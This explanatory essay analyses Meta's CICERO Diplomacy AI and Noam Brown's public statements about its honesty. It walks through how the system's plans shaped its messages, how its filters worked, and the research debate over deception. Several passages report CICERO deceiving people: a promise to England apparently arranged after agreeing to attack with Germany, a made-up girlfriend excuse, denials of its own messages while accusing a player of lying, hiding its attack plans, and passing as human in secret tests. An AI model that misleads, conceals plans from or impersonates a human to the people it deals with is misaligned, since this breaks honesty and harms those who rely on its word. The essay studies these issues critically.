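# Noam Brown's public explanations of CICERO and its honesty

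## What was CICERO, and where did Noam Brown explain it?

CICERO is an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with its human opponents in ordinary English. Researchers at Meta presented it on 22 November 2022 and described it in the journal *Science*. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an anonymous online league. Noam Brown, a co-author, explained the system over the next three years in Twitter posts, podcasts and university talks.

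Honesty comes up in these explanations because Diplomacy allows players to lie, yet a player does well only if others believe them. An AI that ranks near the top might therefore be a very good liar, or it might do well because it mostly tells the truth.

### The game

Diplomacy dates from the 1950s. Brown told the technology podcast No Priors that the game's inventor saw the First World War as a diplomatic failure and wanted to teach people to be better diplomats. Seven players control Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe at the outbreak of that war. Thirty-four of the territories are supply centres, each supporting one army or fleet. The essay *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* puts the number needed to win at eighteen, a bare majority.

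Each turn begins with private negotiations between pairs of players, so France does not hear what England offers Germany. Brown contrasted this with Risk and Settlers of Catan, where players bargain in front of the whole table. After negotiating, every player writes one order for each unit, and all the orders take effect simultaneously. The game has no dice or cards. The sports and culture site Grantland wrote that the only variable is each player's ability to talk others into doing what that player wants.

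Players need allies because all units are equally strong, so one army cannot push another out of a territory by itself. It needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. Early in the game, few players have enough units in the right places, so they need support from a neighbour. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Austria asks Italy to support its army's move into Bohemia, Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return, and Austria agrees.

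Meta AI explains on its page about CICERO that Diplomacy has no binding agreements, so players can misrepresent their plans and double-deal. Italy can promise Austria its support and then order its army into Austrian territory, and Austria will learn of it only when the orders are revealed. Players call an attack on an ally a "stab".

Only one player can win outright, although survivors often agree to a draw, and some online games stop at a turn limit and score players by the centres they hold. Brown compared the position to *The Hunger Games*, where there is only one winner but two players who help each other early both improve their chances of winning. Because partners are always tempted to attack each other, a player needs to gain the trust of people who have good reason to withhold it.

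### How CICERO worked

CICERO has two main parts. The first, the planner, chooses moves. It uses the board position and the conversations so far to predict what the other six players are likely to order, then selects the orders with the best expected result for CICERO. It repeats this calculation each time CICERO sends or receives a message, so the plan can change several times within one turn. CICERO plays the latest version.

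The second part, the dialogue model, writes the messages. It is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the team trained first on internet text and then on messages from human games of Diplomacy. The planner mostly handles strategy. It supplies the moves it predicts for CICERO and for the player addressed, the dialogue model writes a message to fit them, and a set of filters screens the draft before it is sent. In one test position, CICERO was playing England with a plan to land an army in Belgium, and the dialogue model wrote a request for French support there. When the researchers substituted a plan to help France take Belgium, it wrote an offer of support to France instead. Brown told No Priors that this link between a message and a plan was one of the things that set CICERO apart from most language models of the time, which only predicted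 the next word.

The human games came from webDiplomacy.net, a site where people had played casually for almost twenty years. Brown said the collection had about 50,000 games with dialogue and about 13 million messages. The paper's figures are 12,901,662 messages and 40,408 games with dialogue, so Brown's figure for games is about a quarter too high. Another 85,000 or so games had no dialogue. Brown said the project depended on this one site. He searched the internet for others and found that one popular site periodically deleted its records, while several more refused to share theirs.

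The collection was useful, but imitation alone could not produce a strong player. Brown said most of the people in it were fairly weak, and an AI that copies them plays much as they do. The usual remedy in game-playing AI is self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain forms of self-play lead in theory to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee does not hold in games where cooperation matters. Brown gave the example of a negotiating bot trained without human data. It might learn to bargain with its copies in gibberish, and six human players would then ignore it and deal with one another.

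The same thing happens with moves. A bot trained only against itself learns to rely on support where no human would think of giving it. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this in versions of Diplomacy without talk. An agent that reached superhuman strength in two-player games did poorly in games with several people because it had not learned what human allies expect. For CICERO, the team kept self-play but penalised the system for straying too far from human behaviour. Its way of dealing with allies started from what people on webDiplomacy did, and self-play improved on that.

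### Brown, and why the team chose Diplomacy

Brown came to the project from poker. He had worked in algorithmic trading and then spent two years at the Federal Reserve, where he wanted to find ways to structure financial markets to encourage more pro-social behaviour. He came to find economics slow because good ideas still had to get through legislation, and in 2012 he began graduate study in computer science. The speaker's biography for his talk *AI for Imperfect-Information Games* places him at Carnegie Mellon University under Tuomas Sandholm and credits him with Libratus, the first AI to defeat top players at no-limit poker. Libratus won its match against four professionals in January 2017. Its successor, Pluribus, extended the result to six-player poker and cost less than $150 to train. Brown then worked at Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, and moved to OpenAI in 2023.

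Brown had learned about bluffing and hidden cards from poker, but the poker systems did not have to win anyone's cooperation. In 2019, when he and his colleagues were choosing their next problem, others were proposing Hanabi, Werewolf or Settlers of Catan. Brown thought such games were too easy. OpenAI had just released GPT-2, an early language model that impressed him greatly, and AI systems were beating experts at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. He thought that at that rate, five people could crack Settlers of Catan in a year. The team therefore looked for the game that would be hardest to build an AI for, and chose Diplomacy.

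Researchers had worked on Diplomacy since the 1980s, mostly in versions without conversation, and groups at DeepMind and the University of Montreal were using deep learning to make progress on those versions. Meta's team decided to go straight to the full game. Brown said on No Priors that he had been a little afraid to aim so high. He had expected success to take a decade, he said in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, but it took about three years.

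Brown first explained the choice of Diplomacy by its difficulty, and later by its need for cooperation. He argued that an AI meant to be useful outside games has to work with people, which chess and Go do not require. The team did not choose the game as a test of honesty, but the question of lying came up because the rules allow players to lie.

### The public accounts, in order

Brown first explained CICERO on Twitter on 22 November 2022, the day it was announced, mainly in a thread of fourteen posts. OODA Loop's *Building Trust, Cooperation, Deception, and Strategic Reasoning into Natural Language AI Systems* reprints an abridged quotation from the thread, in which Brown describes Diplomacy as "building trust in an environment that encourages players to not trust anyone". He added that other players might lie and might doubt your honesty too. The *Science* paper has almost the same sentence,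 which describes the problem CICERO faced rather than how truthful CICERO was. The last post in the thread linked to the paper and to Zijlstra's *Expert Diplomacy Player vs CICERO AI* (2022), a video in which an expert plays against six copies of the system and provides commentary.

Brown also posted an exchange that day as an example of persuasion, in which CICERO, playing Italy, convinces France that it is not planning to attack. The caption leaves out what the planner intended when CICERO sent the message. This is the most important fact for judging honesty, because the same reassurance could be sincere or false.

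The longest interview followed on 6 December 2022, when Brown spoke to a broad audience on episode 344 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Noam Brown*. The episode lasts more than three and a half hours. The discussion of Diplomacy begins at 1:17:10, a 42-minute section on AI that negotiates with people at 1:27:01, and a section on the ethics of AI at 2:20:12. Fridman's page lists these times but has no transcript, although the podcast app Metacast offers one. According to Summify's machine-made digest, *Noam Brown*, the conversation presents lying as a short-term gain that erodes trust and hurts later results. The digest is a useful pointer to the recording, but it cannot be quoted as Brown's words.

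Two days later the team took questions on Reddit from readers interested in machine learning. Posting as MetaAI_Official, team members gave that winter's most direct answers about lying, though Brown wrote neither of the two best known. In one, signed "AM", a team member wrote that CICERO may change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". In the other, Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, wrote that CICERO "lied" only by accident, because its messages matched its plan when it sent them and it changed the plan afterwards.

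Brown also appeared on Diplomacy Games, a podcast for Diplomacy players, and in February 2023 on two technology shows. No Priors, hosted by the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, is the most useful of all these accounts for checking his words because the show published a complete transcript. The transcript was generated by software and not edited, so it contains many errors (such as "tour test" for "Turing test"), but the meaning is nearly always clear.

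Two passages in it concern honesty. In one, Brown recalls a player who was nervous about CICERO's units near the border. CICERO replied that it understood the worry, had no plan to attack and was going the other way, and it ended with "You have my word." Brown told the hosts that the message was true because CICERO was planning to move in the other direction. He still found it "kind of scary" because it sounded so human. This is better evidence than the Twitter example because Brown describes the plan as well as the message, but it is still one message that he chose.

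The other passage concerns the researchers' own candour. The people in the test games did not know that one of the players was a bot. Brown defended this as the only way to get meaningful results, because people behave very differently once they know. He had feared that someone would spot CICERO within five games and that everyone in the small community would then hunt for the bot, but nobody spotted it. Regardless of how honest CICERO's promises about armies and fleets were, the experiment relied on its opponents mistaking it for a human.

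The second February interview, *Noam Brown, FAIR*, appeared on a podcast for a more technical audience, run by the AI company Imbue. The quotations Imbue published from it are about computing power and predicting human behaviour, not honesty. In one, Brown compares two models of a human driver. He prefers the one that is right 98% of the time and otherwise gets the indicator wrong over the one that is right 99% of the time but otherwise predicts that the driver will go off a bridge.

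Brown later gave talks at Stanford in October 2023 and at Harvard in January 2024. In 2025, by then an OpenAI researcher, he appeared on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. The episode, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, opened with CICERO but was mostly about newer models. Its outline lists the Diplomacy World Championship and how AI had improved Brown's own play.

### Whose words are they?

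The sharpest phrases about CICERO's honesty often appear under or beside Brown's name, but most of them are other people's. The producers of No Priors wrote in the episode description that CICERO "can lie, scheme, build trust, pass as human, and ally with humans". Guo repeated the first part in her introduction, and Brown did not respond to the claim then or later. Podcast directories copied the description, so a listing such as Castbox's *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans* (2023) puts the claim directly above Brown's name and job title. In the transcript, Brown mentions lying when he explains what human players may do to one another, but he never describes CICERO as a liar.

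The favourable phrases about CICERO also need careful attribution. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* traces "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative" to Meta's promotional video. It attributes the line that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab" to Mike Lewis, another of its makers. On Meta AI's page, the clip about honesty as a strength features Goff and a colleague named Adam. Brown appears in a different clip, about patience, focus and empathy.

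## In what sense was CICERO honest, and how did it still betray allies?

CICERO was honest in the narrow sense that its makers built it to write messages that matched the moves it was planning at that moment. The design didn't require it to stick to those moves or to warn anyone when they changed.

### How a plan became a message

In the earlier exchange, CICERO is Austria, and Italy has just asked for support into Bulgaria. The planner considers 35 sets of orders for each player and estimates how likely a person would be to choose each one, given the board and the conversation so far. It then predicts the other players' moves, one player at a time, assuming that people mostly act as their messages suggest but also look after themselves. Finally, it picks the orders with the best expected result for Austria, which here include using the army in Serbia to support Italy's attack on Bulgaria.

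Those orders form CICERO's half of the intent. The other half is a proposal for Italy, for which the planner picks the plausible Italian move that would help Austria most. The dialogue model turns the intent into a message accepting the deal and telling Italy that the Serbian army has its orders.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for writing messages this way: the planner could propose moves that suited both players, and the dialogue model no longer had to work out which moves were legal or sensible. MetaAI_Official also gave the second reason on Reddit. Neither reason is about honesty, although Bakhtin and colleagues note that using the real plan "maximizes Cicero's honesty" as well as its ability to coordinate.

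The planner worked out moves for the current turn only. Each intent also included moves for the turn after, but to save time the team took these from a model that imitates what people tend to propose. When CICERO discussed next year's campaign, it was saying what a human player might say in that position, and the planner had not checked whether the idea was good for CICERO.

### Teaching the model what a promise means

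The dialogue model needed examples of both messages and plans to learn how they were linked. The webDiplomacy records contained messages and orders, but not what players intended when they wrote the messages. The orders were an unreliable guide to those intentions because some players had lied and others had changed their minds later in the turn.

The team therefore trained a separate model to work out which moves a message implied, using turns in which players seemed to have meant what they said. To find those turns, the researchers estimated how likely each one was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% most likely to do so. On a test set of 194 messages, this filtering raised the share of correctly identified moves from 93% to 97%.

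The dialogue model still learned from the liars' messages. Each message was labeled with the moves it appeared to promise, so a message from a player who offered support and then attacked served as an example of how to offer support. The system learned what promises mean from a selection of truthful turns. CICERO's honesty came from the planner, which supplied its actual plan as the basis for each message during play.

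This worked least well when CICERO was about to attack the player it was writing to. People rarely announce an attack to the victim, so the dialogue model had few examples to follow. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes produced intents unlike those in the model's training data.

### What the filters caught and missed

Two Diplomacy experts on the team checked unfiltered messages in 126 positions and found that 93% were consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 76% for a version given neither the plan nor the board.

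One filter looked for the remaining contradictions between CICERO's messages and its plans. It estimated how likely CICERO's planned orders would seem to someone reading the conversation, first without the draft message and then with it. The filter discarded the draft if it made those orders seem noticeably less likely. The researchers tuned this check on 1,013 messages from five games. Experts had marked 20 of the messages as contradicting the plan. The filter caught 13 of those 20 (65%) but also discarded 24% of the other messages. A stricter setting would have caught more contradictions but discarded more harmless messages.

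The filter checked only CICERO's own orders for the current turn, so a false statement about its reasons or about next year could pass. Other filters looked for nonsense but missed some of it. In one test game against a researcher playing Italy, CICERO suggested a move to Venice and later objected to it, and the researcher replied that the move had been CICERO's idea.

Another filter was meant to keep CICERO from revealing its plans. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player should not announce "rock" in advance. In sensitive situations, CICERO drafted eight messages and estimated how the recipient would respond to each. It then discarded the three that led to the worst results for its planned move. A message warning England of an attack would score worse than a friendly message about something else, because the warning would lead England to defend itself.

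### What happened after the message was sent

After CICERO sent a message, its planner ran again. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays France and sincerely offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, CICERO withdraws its fleet as promised. If England answers that it cannot trust France, CICERO uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

A change of plan did not prompt CICERO to write a correction. The part of the system that decided when to send a message took the board and the conversation as input, but not CICERO's current intent. The team added a rule that triggered a message when CICERO's first plan of the turn involved cooperation, but they added no similar rule for when CICERO dropped a plan it had already announced.

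To keep up with the fast online games, the team gave each of the six conversations its own computer and used another to update the orders. Each conversation's computer started a message over only when that correspondent wrote, so a message to England could rest on a plan that ignored what Germany had said a few seconds earlier. Brown and colleagues call such messages "slightly stale".

### Lying, withholding, changing plans and attacking

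Arguments about CICERO often treat four different acts as one. The table separates them, with CICERO as Austria and Italy as its ally.

| Act | Example | What the design did |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Austria promises support while planning to attack Italy | Worked against it, through intents and a filter that missed about a third of contradictions |
| Withholding a plan | Austria discusses Turkey and does not mention the coming attack on Italy | Allowed it, and one filter encouraged it |
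| Changing a plan | Austria sincerely promises support, then finds a better move | Allowed it, with a weak pull towards moves that fit the conversation |
| Attacking an ally | Austria's army enters Italian territory | Allowed it whenever the planner expected a better result |

The size of that weak pull matters because nothing else made past promises count in the final choice of orders. The planner chose the orders *a* with the highest value of *u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln *τ*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is CICERO's expected score, on a scale where outright victory is worth 1, and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose those orders after the same conversation.

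Suppose CICERO has promised Italy support, and people who make that promise are ten times as likely to give the support as to attack. Attacking then carries a penalty of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. The average player scores one-seventh, or about 0.143, so an attack outweighs the promise if it raises CICERO's expected score by more than a twentieth of that average.

The planner mostly used a stronger pull toward typical human moves when predicting other players than when choosing CICERO's own moves. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this left CICERO freer to depart from the usual human move when that move was poor. In practice, CICERO generally expected other players to act more in line with their conversations than it did itself.

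### What Brown and his colleagues said about betrayal

Brown's clearest explanation of why CICERO would turn on an ally is a short answer on Reddit, posted by MetaAI_Official and signed "NB". He wrote that CICERO "always tries to maximize its own score", with a penalty for straying from human-like play. If every move had the same expected value, for example because CICERO was certain to lose, it would play as a person might, which could include retaliating against whoever had attacked it. On this account, CICERO's objective gives no separate weight to loyalty, so an ally is safe as long as CICERO has nothing to gain by attacking it.

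On No Priors, Brown gave an example about lying in which CICERO reassured a nervous neighbour. He said the reassurance was true when CICERO sent it, but he did not say what orders CICERO finally played, so it is unclear whether it kept its word. CICERO also told the player that it could assure them "100%", but a plan that is recalculated after every message cannot justify that certainty. The dialogue model had learned from people how to phrase a solemn promise, but nothing in the planner committed CICERO to keeping it.

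Brown also seems to have acknowledged that CICERO withheld information. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes him as saying that the team filtered out "the most extreme forms of deception" but that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information". The quotation comes from a press article, not a transcript, but it is consistent with the filter against leaks.

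His colleague Mike Lewis made the broadest claim, that the team designed CICERO to "never intentionally backstab". He added in the same tweet, reported in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, that it sometimes changed its mind. "Backstab" is misleading because CICERO's planner chose to betray allies when that improved its score. Lewis's claim is true only if it means that the team did not design CICERO to promise one thing while planning another.

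Andrew Goff's statement that CICERO "lied" only by accident is more careful, and he had better evidence than most, since he says in the same MetaAI_Official answer that he had seen "under the hood". But he gave no figures, and not every false message resulted from a later change of plan. Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, so those messages were false when sent, even if nobody intended them to be.

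### The charge of premeditated deception

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues reject these explanations and call CICERO "an expert liar". They read transcripts of its games and reported that it made promises it never meant to keep, later broke other promises, and told falsehoods.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than telling the truth. They do not require the system to have beliefs or intentions, so a series of promises could count as deceptive even if each matched CICERO's plan at the time. They also say an honest commitment must be sincere when made and kept afterwards, which makes every broken promise a failure of honesty. Their description of the training is less accurate. They write that Meta trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the data, but the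 team selected that subset for the model that labelled the messages, not the one that wrote them.

Park and colleagues' most serious case comes from a game in which CICERO played France. CICERO first agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised to help defend England against any invasion there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that the attack could go ahead and that England thought it had French support. CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain this, because CICERO made its promise to England only after arranging the betrayal with Germany.

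The order of the messages makes the innocent explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The planner ran between messages, so it could have switched from attacking England to defending it and then back. The computers handling England and Germany might also have been working from different plans. Or the dialogue model might have contradicted its intent in a message that the filter missed, which would make the promise a lie, though not a premeditated one. A double change of plan that happens to set up an attack is hard to believe, especially given the remark about what England thought. Whatever the cause, England relied on a false assurance and CICERO's side benefited.

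A record of the intent behind each message would show whether CICERO lied to England. Its promise was a lie if it was planning to help Germany attack, but sincere, perhaps for less than a minute, if it was planning to defend England. Park and colleagues argue from the transcripts, which show what CICERO said and did but not what it was planning. Brown and colleagues list a public data archive and a code release, but only intents logged during the original game could settle the question. Rerunning the code would give weaker evidence because the planner samples moves at random and might reach a different plan.

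In a simpler case from the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England together. One change of plan is enough to explain this, though England was no better off than if CICERO had lied from the start.

In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked a human playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. The attack was clearly a stab and a broken promise, but it is weak evidence that CICERO lied, since nothing shows that it was planning the attack when it made the agreement.

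Here even a full record of intents might not help, because a non-aggression pact covers many turns and the planner worked out only the current one. CICERO may have had no plan to keep the pact or to break it. Its explanation to Russia is easier to check, because the planner predicted Russia's moves every turn, and a log of those predictions would show whether it had predicted an attack. There is reason to doubt the explanation, since Bakhtin and colleagues say their system had little control over how CICERO explained its actions.

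In the third case, CICERO made a false statement about itself rather than its plans. Its computers went down for ten minutes, and when it came back a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's makers, published the exchange. CICERO's intents have no bearing on whether the statement was false, since they contain only moves on the board.

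It seems fairly clear that the dialogue model was imitating people on webDiplomacy, who often chat about their personal lives. The team knew about the problem and blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but this excuse got through. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped CICERO by making it seem human, though they do not show that it affected the game. The model seems to have made the excuse up rather than used it as a strategy. The excuse also suited the researchers' aim of seeing whether CICERO could pass as a person.

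These cases prove that CICERO misled people, but a few selected exchanges cannot show how often it did so in the 5,277 messages it sent. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later examined that question with new games.

### Can sincere messages add up to a betrayal?

A more general objection is that CICERO could repeatedly betray its allies without lying to them. Every message could match the plan behind it, but the planner might favour plans that sound good to an ally now and are easy to drop later.

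Because of how CICERO was trained, it is unlikely to do this deliberately. The team left conversation out of self-play because simulating it would have taken too much computing power, so CICERO couldn't learn over many practice games which promises lead to successful betrayals. A news report carried by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies says the agent learned on its own to balance deception and honesty, but the paper describes no such learning. The researchers chose to base messages on the real plan and added the filters by hand.

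The same result can come about without any long-term scheme. Suppose CICERO sincerely promises Italy that it will not attack. The planner now predicts that Italy, feeling safe, will move its armies away from the border. Attacking Italy would then gain more than it would have before the promise, and the penalty for breaking the promise is small. At the next calculation the planner may select an attack, and the filter against leaks will tend to remove messages that would warn Italy. Italy is then as vulnerable as if CICERO had skillfully lied to it, even though each step followed the rules.

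Bakhtin and colleagues say the planner also did not consider how a conversation might affect relationships over the rest of the game. Brown has argued that a player who lies loses others' trust, but CICERO could not weigh that loss when deciding whether to break a promise.

Brown does not appear to have answered Park and colleagues in public. His Reddit answer and the No Priors interview both came before their paper. His statements in both are compatible with the attacks that Park and colleagues describe, since he never claimed that CICERO was loyal, but do not explain the promise to England.

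## Why did Brown say honesty pays, and how well did fast games test it?

Brown argues that honesty is in a player's own interest. A player who lies may gain something this turn but loses the victim's help for the rest of the game, and that help is usually worth more.

Brown's argument that honesty pays starts from the need for allies. He said on No Priors that "the only way to succeed in this game is by working together". He also pointed out that the revealed orders show who kept their promises and who lied. The source for the last step, that the lost trust outweighs the gain from lying, is a machine-generated summary of his Lex Fridman Podcast interview.

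The weakest part of Brown's argument is its assumption that lies get exposed. If Austria promises Italy support and gives none, Italy can't tell from the revealed orders whether Austria lied or changed its mind, and it has lost the support either way. If players base their trust on those orders, they will reward people who keep promises. CICERO's makers aimed only for promises that were sincere when sent, so Brown's argument supports a stricter standard than theirs. Negotiations are also private, so Russia learns of Austria's broken promise only if somebody mentions it. A lie about a third player, or about next year's plans, may never be discovered.

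In their *Science* article, Bakhtin and colleagues report no measured comparison to support the argument, such as games between an honest CICERO and one that was free to lie. If the team tried a lying version informally, the article gives no scores for it. They make the more modest claim that they reached human-level play with dialogue that was "largely honest and helpful", although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy. Honesty did not stop CICERO from doing well, but a lying version with the same planner might have scored higher or lower.

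The closest measurement is of the filter meant to keep CICERO from leaking its plans. Across 127 test situations, experts preferred messages that passed this filter over discarded ones 62% of the time. This is some evidence for keeping plans private, but it isn't evidence for or against lying about them.

### When a stab starts to pay

An ally's trust is worth more when more of the game is left. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Austria can gain 2 centres by stabbing Italy, while their alliance is worth half a centre to Austria every turn. With eight turns left, Austria gives up 4 centres of future cooperation by stabbing, for a net loss of 2. With four turns left, it breaks even. With three left, it loses only 1.5 centres of cooperation and comes out half a centre ahead.

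Italy can reason the same way. If both players know which turn is the last, each expects the other to attack then, because there is no future cooperation left to lose. Loyalty on the turn before therefore gains them very little, so both have a reason to attack sooner, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn. People rarely follow it all the way back, but it makes the final turns dangerous for any alliance.

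An uncertain ending changes the result. If there is always a 90% chance of another turn, Austria can expect nine more turns on average, however long the game has already lasted. The alliance is then worth 4.5 centres, and stabbing is never the better choice. CICERO's test games, however, had a fixed end, after the game year 1908.

The example also leaves out the effect of lying. Austria loses Italy's trust by attacking, whether or not it reassured Italy beforehand. If a false reassurance keeps Italy's armies away from the border and raises Austria's gain from 2 centres to 3, Austria does better to lie before it stabs. Brown's argument is strong against lying to allies whose help a player will still need, but much weaker against a single lie that prepares a decisive attack.

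### The forty games

CICERO played anonymously in a blitz league on webDiplomacy from 19 August to 13 October 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues report that over 40 games against 82 people, its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%. An even share would be 14.3%, so CICERO scored about 1.8 times that.

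CICERO finished in the top 10%, and it came second among the 19 participants who played five or more games. The digest of the Lex Fridman Podcast interview lists it as second among about 80 players, apparently because the number of opponents was mistaken for the number of players in this ranking.

CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league. Each of the 21 entrants could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. This favoured people who played more games, since they could discard their bad results, and only six entrants played five or more.

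CICERO was clearly a strong player in this league. But it used the same planner and approach to honesty in every game, so the scores cannot show how much either contributed.

### Why Meta did not tell the players

Brown explained on No Priors that the team had to test CICERO in secret because players hired for a private test would know that Meta was working on Diplomacy, guess the purpose and behave differently. He hoped to get perhaps ten games of useful data before somebody noticed. When the hosts asked what had surprised him most about the project, he said that CICERO had lasted all 40 games undetected.

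According to Bakhtin and colleagues, one player suggested in a chat after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. The website tells its users in general terms that it has taken part in AI research, and the team told all the players about CICERO when the study ended.

Brown credited the progress of language models, but he also thought the team had been lucky. People who received a strange message assumed the sender was distracted or drunk. In 2025 he described a more extreme mistake to Latent Space. When a player mentioned something CICERO had written earlier, CICERO would deny writing it. If the player pointed out that the message was still in the chat, CICERO would accuse the player of lying. Brown said people dismissed this too, because they "weren't expecting a bot to be in the games".

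This story does not fit well with the argument that lies destroy trust. CICERO's denials were false and anyone could check them, yet Brown remembers players attributing them to tiredness or trolling. Players may have judged someone who seemed confused less harshly than someone who seemed treacherous, and they may also have been too busy to care.

### What the fast format favoured

Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide CICERO's mistakes. They expect slower games to be harder for it, because players with more time negotiate in more detail. Brown told Latent Space that people who look for a bot can spot it. Both points suggest that the league made CICERO look better than it would in other settings.

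Brown said the team was "really bottlenecked" by the quality of CICERO's language model, and a larger one would probably have negotiated better. CICERO's planner also ignored long-term relationships, so it could not deliberately build trust to use when it mattered most.

The league also gave people little chance to learn how to beat CICERO. Brown told Imbue that his work on poker had taught him to expect such learning, because people are good at finding a bot's weaknesses. He had designed his poker bots to hold up even against opponents who knew their strategy. In the Diplomacy league, 82 people filled 240 opposing seats, or about three each. They could not see one another's usernames and did not know they were playing a bot.

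Outside critics added that CICERO's honesty could be a weakness. Someone who knew that it avoided deliberate lies could ask about its plans every turn and put unusual weight on the answers. Because CICERO played anonymously, its opponents did not know to do this. They also did not know that its planner gave revenge almost no weight. Players often hesitate to betray someone who might spend the rest of the game on revenge, so some would have attacked CICERO more freely if they had known. Anonymity therefore probably raised its score.

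Anonymity makes honesty less valuable. Players who cannot recognise each other carry no reputation into the next game, so lying hurts them less than it would among regular opponents. An honest player might therefore gain more in a league where people used their names.

Critics also argued that five minutes of negotiation suited a computer better than a person. The messages were short and fairly generic, so a small language model could imitate them more easily. Meta AI reports that CICERO sent an average of 130 messages per game, about 22 to each opponent. A person has trouble keeping up six conversations at that speed, and tends to write most to likely allies and little to the player they plan to attack next. Experienced players treat sudden silence as a warning. CICERO could avoid giving that warning, without writing anything false, by continuing to chat with everyone, including a player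 it was about to attack.

The critics thought the fixed finish in 1908 also gave CICERO an advantage, because people often forget to change their strategy as it approaches. Players were competing more for the best position on that date than for an outright win. The finish probably helped CICERO's score, but it also made late betrayals more profitable, so the league was a poor place to look for the long-term rewards of honesty.

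### Games against people who knew

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan of the University of Maryland led a later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, in which researchers ended the secrecy by telling players beforehand that a bot would take part. Jonathan May, a co-author, gave one of the study's main questions in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024): "How much deception is the AI model doing?" The researchers ran 24 games with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of CICERO took the remaining seats.

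CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. They also finished with more centres on average than people playing the same country. The gap was smallest for Italy (4.1 centres against 3.9) and largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

To find out how much conversation mattered, the researchers ran another 180 games with only copies of CICERO. Three copies in each game could send messages and the other four played in silence. In 60 games, the three wrote freely. In another 60, the researchers let through only messages about moves, and in the last 60 they replaced the three copies' messages with random ones from old games.

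The type of message made little difference. Messages about moves alone did best, gaining an estimated 0.2 centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

CICERO's scores thus held up without free conversation, which makes it hard to attribute its wins to honest talk. But no people played in these games. Copies of CICERO already share a playing style, while a human ally may need explanation or reassurance before agreeing to help. A stronger test would restrict CICERO's messages in games against people, which the 24 games with human players did not do.

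To measure deception in those 24 games, the researchers asked people to mark the lies they sent and the messages they suspected of being lies. They also used software to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the final orders. A promised move that the sender did not order counted as a broken commitment, even if the promise had been sincere.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that was not in the recipient's original plan.

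| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.6% | 7.0% |

CICERO broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke them to each other. The measure is rough, because only about half of the messages the software flagged were real broken commitments. It also missed betrayals of alliances in which nobody had promised a particular move. The researchers also logged CICERO's intents, which might have helped separate lies from changes of plan, but they used them to measure persuasion.

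People did not trust CICERO more for its better record of honesty. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions were also usually wrong, since only five of the 162 human messages they suspected were lies by the sender's own account. Brown's argument depends on people noticing who is reliable, and these players mostly did not. But they knew that bots were present and may have distrusted anything that sounded like one.

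People also lied more to CICERO than to each other, marking 273 of their messages to it as lies and 45 of their messages to other people. The researchers divided both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. But people wrote to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other. Dividing each number by the messages sent to that group gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller relative gap but still a large one.

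The study offers only weak support for Brown's view that people can spot a bot when they look for one. Players' guesses improved from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But because most opponents were bots, a player who called everyone a bot would score about 0.8 on the usual version of this measure.

The persuasion results also count against the idea that CICERO won by gaining people's trust. CICERO and the human players each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages, but people succeeded about twice as often with one another as CICERO did with them.

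### Brown's own games

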